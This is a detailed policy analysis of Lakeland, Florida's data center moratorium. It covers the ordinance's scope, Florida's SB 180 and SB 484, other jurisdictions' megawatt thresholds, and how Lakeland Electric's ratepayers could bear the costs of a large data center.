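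Escambia County's attorney, Alison Rogers, proposed a permanent ban in the county's general code, modeled on environmental protection rules, because a moratorium could conflict with SB 180. Rick's Blog's *Packed Chamber Pushes Commissioners Toward Data Center Ban* reported that all five commissioners agreed. The approach may be clever, but it is odd that a law against restrictive rules could lead a county to prefer a ban over a pause. A court might care more about what the ordinance does than where it sits in the code.

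Many other places went ahead with moratoriums. Within about a week in June, Zephyrhills and the counties of Citrus, Hernando, Jackson and Nassau each approved twelve-month moratoriums. Leon County unanimously adopted an 18-month one in October (Harter, 2026, *Leon County commissioners approve data center moratorium*). Lakeland's pause looks ordinary beside these, though they don't prove that such pauses are legal.

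### Permanent rules since August

Lakeland does not seem to have published a draft of its permanent rules by early December 2026. Staff may well be working on one, but residents cannot easily tell whether the work is on time. The ordinance lists subjects for staff to consider, including noise, fuel storage, jobs and tax revenue. It sets no date for a draft, although North Carolina would have required a schedule.

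The moratorium expires in early August 2027 unless the commissioners end it sooner. The ordinance allows staff to use a study of large data centers that SB 484 requires, but the state has until July 1, 2027, to finish it. If the state takes that long, the city will have only about a month to read the study, write rules and hold the two hearings needed to change the comprehensive plan, one before the local planning board and one before the commission.

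Lakeland's moratorium also expires about two months before SB 180's freeze ends. Rules that allow some data centers in a few industrial districts should be fairly safe, because they would loosen a code that now presumably bars them all. Stricter rules for other large power users would be riskier. Leon County's 18-month moratorium will last into the spring of 2028, so its commissioners can wait until the freeze is over. Lakeland would have to extend its moratorium to do the same. Lake County extended its own in October, through June 2027, according to WFTV's *Lake County extends data center moratorium through June 2027* (2026). A hurricane near Polk County before Lakeland's moratorium expires could prevent the city from extending it for a year.

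## The argument that the pause covers too much

Stephanie Madden, Mike Musick and Ashley Troutman all said on August 3 that Lakeland needed a pause, then voted against the one in front of them. They objected that it covered every data center, whatever its size. Their argument has four steps:

1. The harms that residents fear come from sites that draw very large amounts of power.
2. The ordinance stops new data centers of any size.
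3. It therefore blocks small projects that would do little harm and might be useful.
4. The commissioners should have paused only the very large ones.

Troutman wanted smaller proposals to go through the city's normal review while staff studied exceptionally large power users, LkldNow reported. He said he was not asking his colleagues to "take on a Fort Meade project", meaning the 4.5-million-square-foot data center proposed in the south of the county. Madden thought a small data center might suit an existing warehouse, particularly if it brought fewer trucks than another distribution center would. Musick disliked the terminology and the way the ordinance was written.

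The dissenters read the ordinance correctly and were mostly right about where the harm comes from. The third step of their argument is weak because the city's code probably already blocked most small data centers.

### What the ordinance covers

For twelve months, city staff may not accept, process, review or approve an application related to "a Data Center or Large Load Customer". These are separate categories, so the pause applies even to a project that fits only one of them.

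The City of Lakeland took its definition of a data center from SB 484. The definition covers a separate building used mainly for computing equipment, or part of a larger building if that part has its own system to control temperature and humidity for the computers. It sets no minimum size.

A large load customer is a customer in any business that expects its monthly peak to reach at least 50 megawatts at a single location. The peak is the highest average over any 15 minutes, so a steel mill that usually draws 35 megawatts would qualify if it expected to run at 52 for 15 minutes.

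The pause applies to all data centers, and the 50-megawatt threshold applies only to other businesses. LkldNow's report on the vote is easy to misread on this point because it described a moratorium on "new data centers and other businesses expected to use at least 50 megawatts". City Attorney Palmer Davis was clearer on July 6, when he told the commissioners that the draft covered "any data center, whether it's 50 megawatts monthly peak load or not", according to LkldNow.

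The confusion is understandable, because the pause began as a narrower proposal. On June 10, *Lakeland considers 12-month data center moratorium after 'Project Swan' backlash* (Bayron, 2026) reported that Davis would look at how to define a "hyperscale" data center legally. Two days later he suggested the 50-megawatt limit. The television station Tampa Bay 28 then reported that he had described a moratorium on "large data centers" and other large load customers. But the City of Lakeland's *Business Impact Estimate* (2026), which staff posted on June 26, described a pause on any data center run as a commercial service. The size limit had disappeared in about two weeks, before the public had commented on a draft. The commissioners adopted the text for the City of Lakeland's July 20 hearing unchanged, so the dissenters won no changes between the two official hearings.

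Florida's SB 484 includes a narrower term, "large-scale data center," which it defines as a location with a data center on site and an expected monthly peak of at least 50 megawatts. Lakeland instead copied the broader definition just above it in the bill.

### Server rooms, existing sites and land outside the city

Davis worried that the state's definition of a data center covered equipment that is routine for any business. The ordinance addresses this by exempting server rooms, computer rooms, network closets and similar areas that meet two conditions. They must be "customarily incidental and subordinate" to a building or site with a different main purpose, and they must support the occupant's own operations, not those of third parties elsewhere.

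On July 6 Davis described only the second test, saying the question was whether a data center served offsite users or the business itself. The first test makes the pause somewhat broader. If a supermarket chain put up a separate building on its own lot just for its own servers, the ordinance, read literally, would cover it because the building's main purpose would be to house computers, even though it would serve no outside customers.

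Data centers that were already operating lawfully may continue, and their owners may maintain and repair the buildings but may not increase, expand or intensify the use. The ordinance does not define "intensify", so it is unclear whether an owner could replace old servers with new ones that draw more power.

Applications that were pending on August 3 have to wait unless the city had already issued a final approval. Vested rights survive, but a concept plan or an early meeting with staff does not create them. That clause fits Project Swan, which had only reached concept review. A company that thinks staff have wrongly applied the pause to it can seek "any remedy available at law or in equity", which probably means going to court. The ordinance has no procedure for exempting a harmless project, so the commissioners would have to amend the moratorium to excuse one.

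The pause also applies outside the city limits to any data center or large load customer that would use Lakeland's electricity, water, wastewater or other utilities. One speaker on August 3 said that nearly 70 percent of Lakeland Electric's service area lies outside the city.

### Testing the definitions

A hospital's server room is clearly exempt because it is incidental to the hospital and serves the hospital's own work. If the hospital rented spare capacity to unrelated clinics, the room would no longer meet the second condition.

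Cologix, a company that houses computer equipment for other businesses, is a harder case. Brian Rewis, the city's director of community and economic development, called it probably the best-known facility in Lakeland that might count as an existing data center. The facility uses about 0.35 megawatts of electricity, which is 0.7 percent of the state's threshold for a large load customer. Project Swan would have drawn nearly 300 times as much. Cologix also uses 21,000 gallons of water a month, which Rewis said was barely more than some single-family houses use. A typical American family uses around 9,000 gallons a month, but 21,000 is still a trivial amount for a business.

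The clearest example of the pause covering too much is Cologix, which can stay open but cannot expand. A manufacturer already drawing 18 megawatts could apply to add another 20 during the same year, because its total would still be under 50 megawatts and it would not be a data center. Lakeland Electric ranked the one data center it knew of 49th among its customers, so dozens of larger customers do not face this restriction. Allowing existing sites to grow by, say, half a megawatt would have fixed the problem at almost no risk.

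The pause covers a 5-megawatt data center in a reused warehouse, the sort of project Madden had in mind, if it would serve outside customers. It probably also covers one that would serve only its owner, because the computers would be the main use of the building.

Lakeland's pause also covers a new 60-megawatt factory, because it would be a large load customer. None of the dissenters seems to have objected to this, although a factory has nothing to do with the dispute over data centers. Lakeland had no existing customer of that size, so the rule affected only new customers and any existing customer planning a very large expansion.

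State law sets the rules for shared and separate sites. Two tenants that each draw 30 megawatts at one site under a colocation agreement, in which several customers keep equipment in the same facility, count together as one 60-megawatt large load customer. A company with two 30-megawatt sites on opposite sides of town is not a large load customer, because the definition does not combine the loads of separate locations. Florida Statutes' *Large load tariffs for public electric utilities* (2026) also bars a customer from splitting the load at one location into several smaller connections to stay under 50 megawatts.

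In Lakeland, these distinctions matter only for factories and other businesses that are not data centers. If the tenants or the two separate sites are data centers for outside customers, the pause covers them anyway. If the pause had set a 50-megawatt limit for data centers, the company with two separate sites could have built 60 megawatts of data centers in Lakeland while it was in effect.

Project Swan falls into both categories, as a 100-megawatt site that would have stored data for others. A narrower pause would have stopped the one project that residents had come to oppose, at least as the developer described it. But Ryan Companies gave the 100-megawatt figure for the site when "fully built out". A developer facing a 50-megawatt limit could apply for a 49-megawatt first phase and say little about the second. The definition counts the load a customer anticipates, but that would help the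 city only if it could show what the developer planned.

### Whether small data centers do any harm

City staff agreed with much of the dissenters' first premise. Chuck Barmby, the development review manager, said that Lakeland's two or three existing data centers needed very little water or electricity and were not what worried the public. Rewis complained that people used the same term for both a closet with a couple of servers and the Fort Meade proposal.

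Power and water demand depend heavily on a data center's size, though the cooling system matters too. For noise, the distance to the nearest house can matter as much as the number of megawatts. A 5-megawatt site with diesel generators 100 feet from a bedroom may bother its neighbors more than a far larger site half a mile away. Whether Madden's warehouse would be a good place for a data center depends on what is next door.

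Durham County sensibly exempts smaller data centers only if they also use closed-loop cooling and have no diesel backup generators. Lakeland could have copied that exemption. A small data center that met those conditions would be hard to object to, and staff would not need a year to understand it.

None of the three dissenters seems to have named an actual small project that the pause would stop, so on August 3 the harm from the broad wording was hypothetical, apart from the limits on existing sites. Their objection could still be right, because a developer who reads the ordinance has no reason to come forward.

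### The city attorney's reply

Davis answered that the current code gave staff no clear basis for approving a small data center for outside customers while rejecting a larger one. The code does not mention data centers of any size.

Suppose a developer overcame the city's presumption against unlisted uses by persuading staff that a 5-megawatt data center was essentially the same as a warehouse. The next applicant, with a 45-megawatt project, would cite that decision and ask which line of the code made its building different. Staff could point to the noise or the power demand, but they would be inventing the standard themselves.

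This is a good reason not to approve small data centers under the old code, but a weaker reason for leaving a size limit out of the moratorium. The moratorium could itself have provided the clear basis that Davis said was missing, because the ordinance overrides any conflicting part of the city code. If it had paused data centers of 5 megawatts and up, staff could have cited that limit to refuse the 45-megawatt project.

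The limit would have worked only until the pause ended. After that, the approval of the smaller site might have caused the city serious problems unless staff had finished the permanent rules on time.

Troutman wanted small projects to continue through normal review, but under normal review the presumption is that data centers are prohibited. Narrowing the moratorium would have let a small developer file an application without giving staff any new reason to approve it. The commissioners would have had to change the development code to allow small data centers, and the ordinance already directs staff to consider where data centers belong.

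The presumption is not absolute, however, and the applicant most likely to overcome it is someone who wants to put a small, quiet data center in an existing warehouse. The city had good reason to expect the pause to affect few businesses, but any project it stops that the city would otherwise have approved is probably the kind Madden wanted to allow, and might be among the least objectionable.

The dissenters' case is even stronger outside the city limits. Lakeland's code does not apply there, so a small data center might need only electricity and water from the city. The city expected the pause to affect few businesses partly because of the code, but that reasoning fails for a 2-megawatt data center on land where Polk County's rules permit one. Florida utilities generally have exclusive territories, so the owner could not just buy power from another utility. Davis's reply about the code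 does not justify refusing to serve that customer.

### What other thresholds would have let through

Montgomery County, Maryland, had much the same gap in its code. It already had at least four data centers but no legal definition of one, which council member Dawn Luedtke called "a big problem", according to the news outlet The Banner. *Data Center Legislation* (Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles, 2026), a July 15 memo by three council members, proposed defining a hyperscale data center and prohibiting it in every zone until the county had full rules. On July 28, the council passed a version of this proposal and, by a vote of 11 to 0, adopted an 18-month moratorium, according to MyMCMedia's *Montgomery County pauses new data centers for 18 months*.

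The county's definition covers a building or group of buildings with a projected "aggregate monthly electricity demand of at least 25 megawatts". This gave its staff a basis for treating large and small sites differently, which Davis said Lakeland's staff lacked. The council voted about two weeks after the memo, although it was amending a zoning bill that was already pending.

The definition is ambiguous because "monthly demand" in megawatts could mean the month's peak or its average. It is therefore unclear whether the pause covers a site that peaks at 28 megawatts and averages 22. Florida's 15-minute rule avoids this ambiguity.

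The project that prompted the Maryland dispute, a campus proposed at the former Dickerson power station, was about 360 megawatts, according to the Montgomery County Civic Federation (2026). A threshold of 10, 25 or 50 megawatts would have stopped it, and Project Swan would also have exceeded all three. The choice of threshold mostly affects medium-sized projects, which few people at these hearings came to discuss.

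Savannah, Georgia, chose a limit of 10 megawatts when its council unanimously adopted a 155-day moratorium on August 27. The city's *Savannah Data Center Moratorium Ordinance* counts data centers together if they share infrastructure, have common owners or lie within 1,000 feet of one another. It also bars developers from dividing or phasing a project to stay under the limit, so they could not use the 49-megawatt first phase there.

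Savannah's threshold had an effect almost immediately. The city had accepted a permit for a data center of less than 25,000 square feet, and another was pending, The Current GA (2026) reported. Both would probably have had to wait under wording like Lakeland's. Savannah also lets owners of small existing data centers replace equipment and expand, as long as the centers stay below 10 megawatts and are not in a large warehouse.

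Savannah was much stricter about warehouses than the Lakeland dissenters were. It paused the full or partial conversion of any warehouse or industrial building of 200,000 square feet or more into a data center, regardless of how much power the data center would use. Smaller operators had already looked at reusing empty buildings, and the city had several million square feet of vacant warehouse space, according to AJC's *Savannah to vote on data center moratorium amid Georgia coast concerns* (2026).

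The council reasoned that converted buildings would no longer be available to other industrial employers. Madden liked that a data center would bring fewer trucks than a distribution center, while Savannah worried about losing the businesses that send the trucks. Both are reasonable concerns, and a city with many empty warehouses can probably spare a few. But Savannah's rule oddly allows a company to build a new 5-megawatt data center on an empty lot and forbids it from putting the same equipment in a corner of a vacant 250,000-square-foot warehouse.

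The table shows how each set of rules applies to the cases above. The "50 MW only" column shows a pause limited to large load customers, as Davis first suggested.

| Project | Lakeland as adopted | 50 MW only | Montgomery County (25 MW) | Savannah (10 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital server room | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Cologix growing to 0.5 MW | Paused | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
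| 5 MW data center in a 100,000-square-foot warehouse | Paused | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 5 MW data center in a 250,000-square-foot warehouse | Paused | Allowed | Allowed | Paused |
| 20 MW data center | Paused | Allowed | Allowed | Paused |
| Two 30 MW data center tenants sharing a site | Paused | Paused | Paused | Paused |
| One firm's two separate 30 MW data centers | Paused | Allowed | Paused | Paused |
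| 60 MW factory | Paused | Paused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Project Swan, about 100 MW | Paused | Paused | Paused | Paused |

"Allowed" means only that the moratorium would not stop the project. Ordinary zoning rules might still block it, as they might block the small projects in Lakeland.

A 50-megawatt limit looks too high for Lakeland because it would have allowed a data center more than twice the size of the utility's largest existing load. Montgomery County's 25-megawatt limit would also have allowed one larger than that load. A limit of 5 or 10 megawatts would have addressed most of the dissenters' complaint while still stopping anything that could strain the city's power supply.

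### The legal case for 50 megawatts

SB 484's sentence on local authority covers only customers of 50 megawatts or more. That threshold has no special engineering meaning. During the 2026 session, the Florida Senate's bill used 50 megawatts and a House bill used 25, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and the Senate's figure became law.

Palm Beach County planned its own one-year moratorium around that wording. Its *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026) proposed to pause only data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Staff reasoned that this would not conflict with SB 180's freeze on stricter local rules, because the legislature had since confirmed local authority over customers of that size. Lawyers elsewhere were less sure how the two laws fit together, but a county that limits its pause to data centers of 50 megawatts or more can at least cite the newer law. The Lakeland dissenters could have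 used this argument, but there is no sign that they did.

The county's draft also excluded property damaged by Hurricanes Debby, Helene or Milton, on which SB 180 bars moratoriums. Lakeland's ordinance has no such exclusion. The omission hardly matters for Project Swan's undeveloped land, but the owner of a warehouse damaged by Milton might have a good claim that the city could not pause the building's conversion.

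Other Florida governments made different choices. The county's staff listed ten moratoriums:

| Threshold | Counties |
|---|---|
| None | Citrus, Clay, Jackson, Miami-Dade, Nassau |
| 2.5 MW | Pasco |
| 5 MW | Bay |
| 50 MW | Holmes, Leon, Walton |

Lakeland's decision to cover data centers of every size was therefore common. Pasco and Bay took roughly the middle approach that would have suited Lakeland, though neither can rely on SB 484 for projects between its own threshold and 50 megawatts.

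Permanent rules can distinguish between types of data centers more precisely than a moratorium does. Statesboro, Georgia, has rules close to what Madden wanted. The city allows server rooms and small modular centers without a special vote if they take up no more than 15 percent of a building, according to The Georgia Virtue's *Statesboro Council Approves Data Center Ordinance in 3-1 Vote*. It also permits "edge" facilities on 10 to 50 acres, and can waive the lot size, setback and buffer rules for one in a reused building that meets its sound and water requirements.

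Statesboro prohibits "hyperscale" facilities, which it defines as those on more than 50 acres with a structure of 10,000 to 500,000 square feet. Project Swan's developer called the project an edge facility, but at 60.5 acres it would have been too large to count as one in Statesboro. It would also have been too large to count as hyperscale at the 600,000 square feet first proposed.

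## The argument that the city utility needs time

Lakeland had a reason to wait that Stokes County lacked. The city owns Lakeland Electric, so if the utility signed a bad contract with a data center, its other customers would have to cover the loss. Stokes County, which Duke Energy serves, runs no electric utility. Lakeland's argument goes like this:

1. Lakeland Electric has no shareholders to absorb a loss, so its customers would pay.
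2. A large data center would need far more power than any customer the utility has served.
3. The utility has no rate or standard contract designed for such a customer.
4. Writing them takes time, especially while state and federal rules are changing.
5. Therefore the city should not accept applications until the utility is ready.

The utility's filings support the first two premises. The conclusion is harder to defend, because a city that owns its utility might be able to delay signing a contract without adopting a moratorium.

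### What 100 megawatts would mean for Lakeland

The Publix complex, the utility's largest customer on a single meter, reached its 18 megawatts gradually. Scott Bishop, the acting general manager, told commissioners that no new customer had ever asked for 50 or 100 megawatts at once, LkldNow reported.

On July 6, Commissioner Stephanie Madden asked whether the city could generate enough power for a customer above 50 megawatts. Lakeland Electric's *Ten-Year Site Plan 2026-2035* (2026), filed with the state that spring, suggests that the utility could not without building new plants or buying more power. The plan forecast a peak of 754 megawatts for the summer of 2026. The utility's plants could produce 778 megawatts in summer and 839 in winter, and it had arranged to buy another 107 for the summer.

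The utility has to keep a reserve of at least 15 percent above its forecast peak, in case a plant breaks down or the weather is worse than expected. Beyond that reserve, it had 18 megawatts to spare in summer 2026, enough for one more customer the size of the Publix complex. It expected that surplus to fall to 4 megawatts in 2027.

Project Swan's 100 megawatts would equal about 13 percent of Lakeland Electric's 2026 summer peak (100 ÷ 754). If the data center had opened in 2027, the utility would have fallen about 110 megawatts short of its required reserve. That shortfall is nearly the output of the 120-megawatt engine plant the utility finished in January 2025. Lakeland Electric expected its summer peak to grow by 83 megawatts between 2026 and 2035, so Project Swan alone would have added more than nine years of expected growth.

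A data center also runs day and night. At a constant 100 megawatts, it would use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, about a quarter of the electricity the utility sold in 2025.

The utility had little spare capacity the previous winter. On February 2, 2026, when the temperature fell to 26 degrees, demand reached 783 megawatts, according to Lakeland Electric's *Review of the 2026 Ten-Year Site Plans for Florida's Electric Utilities* (2026). To get through the morning, the utility bought emergency power, urged customers to use less, and asked those with emergency generators to run them. Another 100 megawatts would have taken demand to 883, well above what the city's plants can produce in winter.

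A data center that agreed to cut its demand on such mornings would need less new capacity. Lakeland Electric had no program for this, but after the cold snap it planned to study a program that would pay customers to use less power in emergencies. A developer could also offer to bring its own gas turbine. Bishop told commissioners on July 20 that this would take "some finagling" under Florida's rules and that manufacturers had a backlog of three to five years, according to LkldNow.

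### How other customers end up paying

A data center can raise other people's bills even if nobody intends it to:

1. A developer asks for 100 megawatts.
2. The utility borrows money to build a substation, power lines and a generating plant.
3. It sets the data center's charges so that they will repay the debt over several decades.
4. The data center cancels, closes, or uses less power than it ordered.
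5. The utility still owes the same debt, so it raises everyone else's rates.

As an illustration, suppose the plant costs $170 million and the substation and lines cost $30 million. If the city borrows the full $200 million for 30 years at 5 percent interest, it owes about $13 million a year. Suppose also that the data center's charges cover the whole payment when it uses 100 megawatts, and fall in proportion when it uses less.

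The table spreads any shortfall evenly over the 3.53 billion kilowatt-hours that Lakeland Electric sold in 2025. The average household used 14,183 of them.

| What the data center does | Yearly shortfall | Yearly cost to an average household |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all 100 MW | None | None |
| Uses 60 MW | $5.2 million | $21 |
| Closes, or never opens | $13 million | $52 |

Most households could manage $52 a year, but they might have to pay it for decades. If the data center closed after five years, the city would still owe about $183 million.

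This example probably overstates the loss, because Lakeland's utility could use the spare plant to replace much of the 184 megawatts of purchased power it expected to rely on by the summer of 2035. A substation beside an empty data center would be harder to reuse.

Other customers could also pay more for fuel, even if the data center pays every bill on time. Lakeland Electric (2026) says it passes the cost of fuel directly to customers. The City Commission sets the fuel charge, which it lowered to 4.7 cents per kilowatt-hour from October 1. To serve a data center, the utility might have to run less efficient plants or buy expensive power. If the extra electricity cost one cent more per kilowatt-hour than the average and all customers shared the difference, a typical household would pay about $28 more a year.

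A large customer can also lower other people's bills, if it pays more than it costs to serve and helps cover the utility's existing expenses. Duke Energy Florida, a private utility, told regulators that parts of Virginia and Georgia with huge new data centers had not seen residential rates spike, according to E&E News' *Duke points to Virginia, Georgia to defend proposed data center rates*. Duke was defending its own proposal, and those places have much larger utilities than Lakeland's. Still, its evidence suggests that higher bills are not inevitable, though a great deal depends on the contract.

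### Contract terms that protect customers

The developer pays for the connection (the substation and lines) before the utility builds it. In the example, this cuts the city's debt from $200 million to $170 million and its yearly payment to about $11 million. The advance payment also covers the equipment that would be hardest to reuse.

A **minimum bill** requires the data center to pay for most or all of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. With an 80 percent minimum, a site that drew only 60 megawatts would pay about $8.8 million a year toward the plant, leaving a shortfall of about $2.2 million, or $9 per household. A 100 percent minimum would eliminate the shortfall.

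The utility could require a long contract with an exit fee, so that a company leaving early would pay what the city still owed for the plant, about $156 million after five years. But if the contract ran for 15 years and the debt for 30, the company could leave when the contract ended, without paying the fee, while the city still owed about $115 million. To prevent this, the utility would need a longer contract or charges that repaid the debt faster.

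Developers often set up a separate company for each project, and that company may have little money if the project fails. A deposit worth three months of bills would cover a late payment but not a $156 million exit fee, so the utility would want a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from a wealthy parent company.

The utility could also charge the data center separately for the fuel and purchased power needed to serve it.

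These terms are not unusual. Florida Power & Light's large-load rates already include long contracts with penalties for leaving early, NewsRadio 92.3 reported. Lakeland could borrow much of the wording, but it would still have to work out its own costs, because a 15-year contract that may be long enough for a utility with spare plants may be much too short if the utility has to build new ones.

### What Bishop wanted the time for

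Bishop told commissioners on July 20 that during the pause, Lakeland Electric would set up a process for connecting large customers, study whether and how it could serve them, and develop a rate with "zero impact" on everyone else. By August he had added to this list policies on who pays for new infrastructure and what happens when a developer cancels.

He also gave the best reply to his own argument when he said, "We already have barriers in place." He explained that the utility checks whether it has the capacity to serve each large new customer. A request might be manageable in one location but need a new substation in another. He had told commissioners in July that even without a moratorium, getting a 100-megawatt customer running would take "herculean" efforts.

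If so, Project Swan was not about to connect to the grid, and the utility might have had years to write a contract. The city could have told the developer that it would not sign anything until the new rate was ready. This is close to Sonya Cox's argument in Stokes County that officials who control the final decision don't need a formal pause.

But the existing review seems mainly to establish whether the grid can serve a customer and what the utility would have to build. It does not settle who pays if the customer leaves in year six. Without a published policy, the utility, which has never signed such a contract, would have to negotiate that with a developer that has probably signed several. A refusal would also look arbitrary if staff could not point to a rule, and the moratorium gives them one for a year.

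Lakeland Electric had some concrete need for new terms. In answers filed with its ten-year plan in May, it told state regulators that it was discussing a possible contract with a large data center that could require new generation, but it did not name the company. Project Swan, which became public a few weeks later, may have been the same project.

The utility also sounded much less worried in those answers than Bishop did in the summer. It wrote that Florida regulations "clearly favor" it because a data center must pay for any additional infrastructure it needs. That may be true of grid connections, but it leaves open who pays for a power plant after a customer leaves. If the utility was relying on SB 484, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed the day the state filed its answers, it was probably mistaken.

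### Why SB 484 does not settle the matter

Florida's SB 484 makes each large load customer pay its full cost of service, including connections, additional transmission and generation, and maintenance. The law does not allow other customers to bear the risk that a large load customer fails to pay. It also lists tools that regulators may approve, including advance payments, minimum bills, financial guarantees and exit fees.

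These rules apply to "public utilities", which in Florida mostly means private companies such as Duke. The state's definition excludes utilities that cities own, so Lakeland Electric did not have to file a large-load tariff (a published set of prices and terms) by the law's October 1 deadline, and SB 484 does not require it to charge a data center the full cost. The Florida Public Service Commission, which regulates the private utilities, has some authority over how city utilities structure their rates. But SB 484 does not require the commission to impose these protections on city utilities, so Lakeland has to write its own.

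The city utility could learn from the dispute over Duke Energy Florida's proposal, which the advocacy group Food & Water Watch called the first test of the new law. Duke proposed a minimum contract length, a minimum monthly bill, security requirements and exit terms, according to a memo by the commission's staff, *Petition for a limited proceeding to approve large load tariff* (Guffey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Customers would prepay the full estimated cost of extending service and pay a nonrefundable fee for their effect on the system.

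However, Duke did not propose a new price. Large customers would pay existing business rates until Duke's next rate case. Walt Trierweiler, the state's public counsel, who represents utility customers, said the plan "doesn't attempt to comply" with the law's most basic provisions (DiGangi, 2026, *Duke Energy Florida asks to punt on rate for large load customers*). He had a point, because a contract guaranteeing that a data center pays its bills for 20 years is little help if the bills are too low.

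Duke answered that its shareholders, not its customers, would cover the costs if a data center could not pay, according to *Florida utility regulators will decide if Duke Energy's data center tariff protects residents* (Meszaros, 2026). Critics doubted that customers would be so well protected. Lakeland could not make the same promise, because its customers are the only people it can bill.

Duke's experts also argued that delaying the tariff would leave existing customers at risk. This objection is reasonable for a utility that may have to connect a data center while regulators are still debating it. It is weaker in Lakeland, where the moratorium stops new service as well as applications.

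The commission's staff suggested changes to Duke's terms, including its security requirement, and scheduled a vote for November 3. Even if the commissioners approve the tariff, Duke's current rate settlement will run through the end of 2027, several months after Lakeland's pause expires. Lakeland may therefore be able to copy Duke's contract terms but not a finished price.

Federal rules may not arrive in time either. Bishop wanted to see new federal guidelines on connecting large customers before Lakeland settled its own. In October, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved transmission rules for large customers of Duke Energy Carolinas, the Duke company that serves the Stokes County area. *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns* (Howland, 2026) reports that Commissioner David Rosner called the new protections "meaningful, if imperfect" and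 said that consumer protections were inadequate across the country. Stokes residents share the risk of shifted costs with Duke's other customers, but their county commissioners cannot write the contract.

Lakeland Electric does not seem to have adopted its own large-load rate by early December. Its new base rates, which took effect on October 1, include a class for customers above 5 megawatts, according to the utility's rate sheet. Unless the city adds another class, a 100-megawatt data center could pay under the same schedule as a 10-megawatt factory. The argument for taking time becomes less convincing if the utility has not drafted a large-load rate by the summer of 2027.

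### Water

The case for waiting is weaker for water. Joe Costine, the city's water utilities director, told commissioners that other customers do not pay for the pipes or plants that a new project needs. Lakeland's permit allows 35 million gallons a day until December 2038. Demand sometimes reaches 40 million, so the limit is presumably an average. The city can pump up to 59 million gallons a day.

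Water use on peak days already exceeds the permitted figure, which is a reason for caution, but a state agency also reviews the largest projects. If Lakeland could not supply a company with water, the company would have to ask the regional water district for its own well permit. Under SB 484, a data center of 50 megawatts or more must show that its water use would not interfere with existing legal users, and the district must hold a hearing before approving the permit. The district must also require the data center to use reclaimed water where available and feasible. Unlike the law's electricity rules, these requirements apply regardless of who owns the local power company.

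### Customers outside the city limits

Lakeland Electric reports that 174 of the 246 square miles it serves, or 71 percent, are outside the city limits. Lakeland decides whether its utility serves a customer there, but Polk County or another local government decides what the customer may build.

If Polk County approved a 100-megawatt data center a mile outside the city limits, the utility probably couldn't keep refusing service after the moratorium ends, because a utility with an exclusive territory generally has to serve customers in it on reasonable terms. Lakeland would then have to protect itself mainly through the terms of that service.

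The large-load rate therefore matters more than the zoning rules in most of the territory, but the moratorium ordinance sets no deadline for adopting the rate. If the city finished its zoning rules and ended the pause early, it could protect land inside the city limits but leave its electric customers exposed to a project outside them.

Those customers include people who cannot vote in city elections. They have some say through the city's Utility Committee, where appointed customer advisors from inside and outside the city limits sit with the mayor and commissioners. That committee approved the October base rates. Its members from outside the city would have an unusually direct interest in the details of a data center rate, since the next large project could easily be in their part of the territory, and they would share the cost if it failed.
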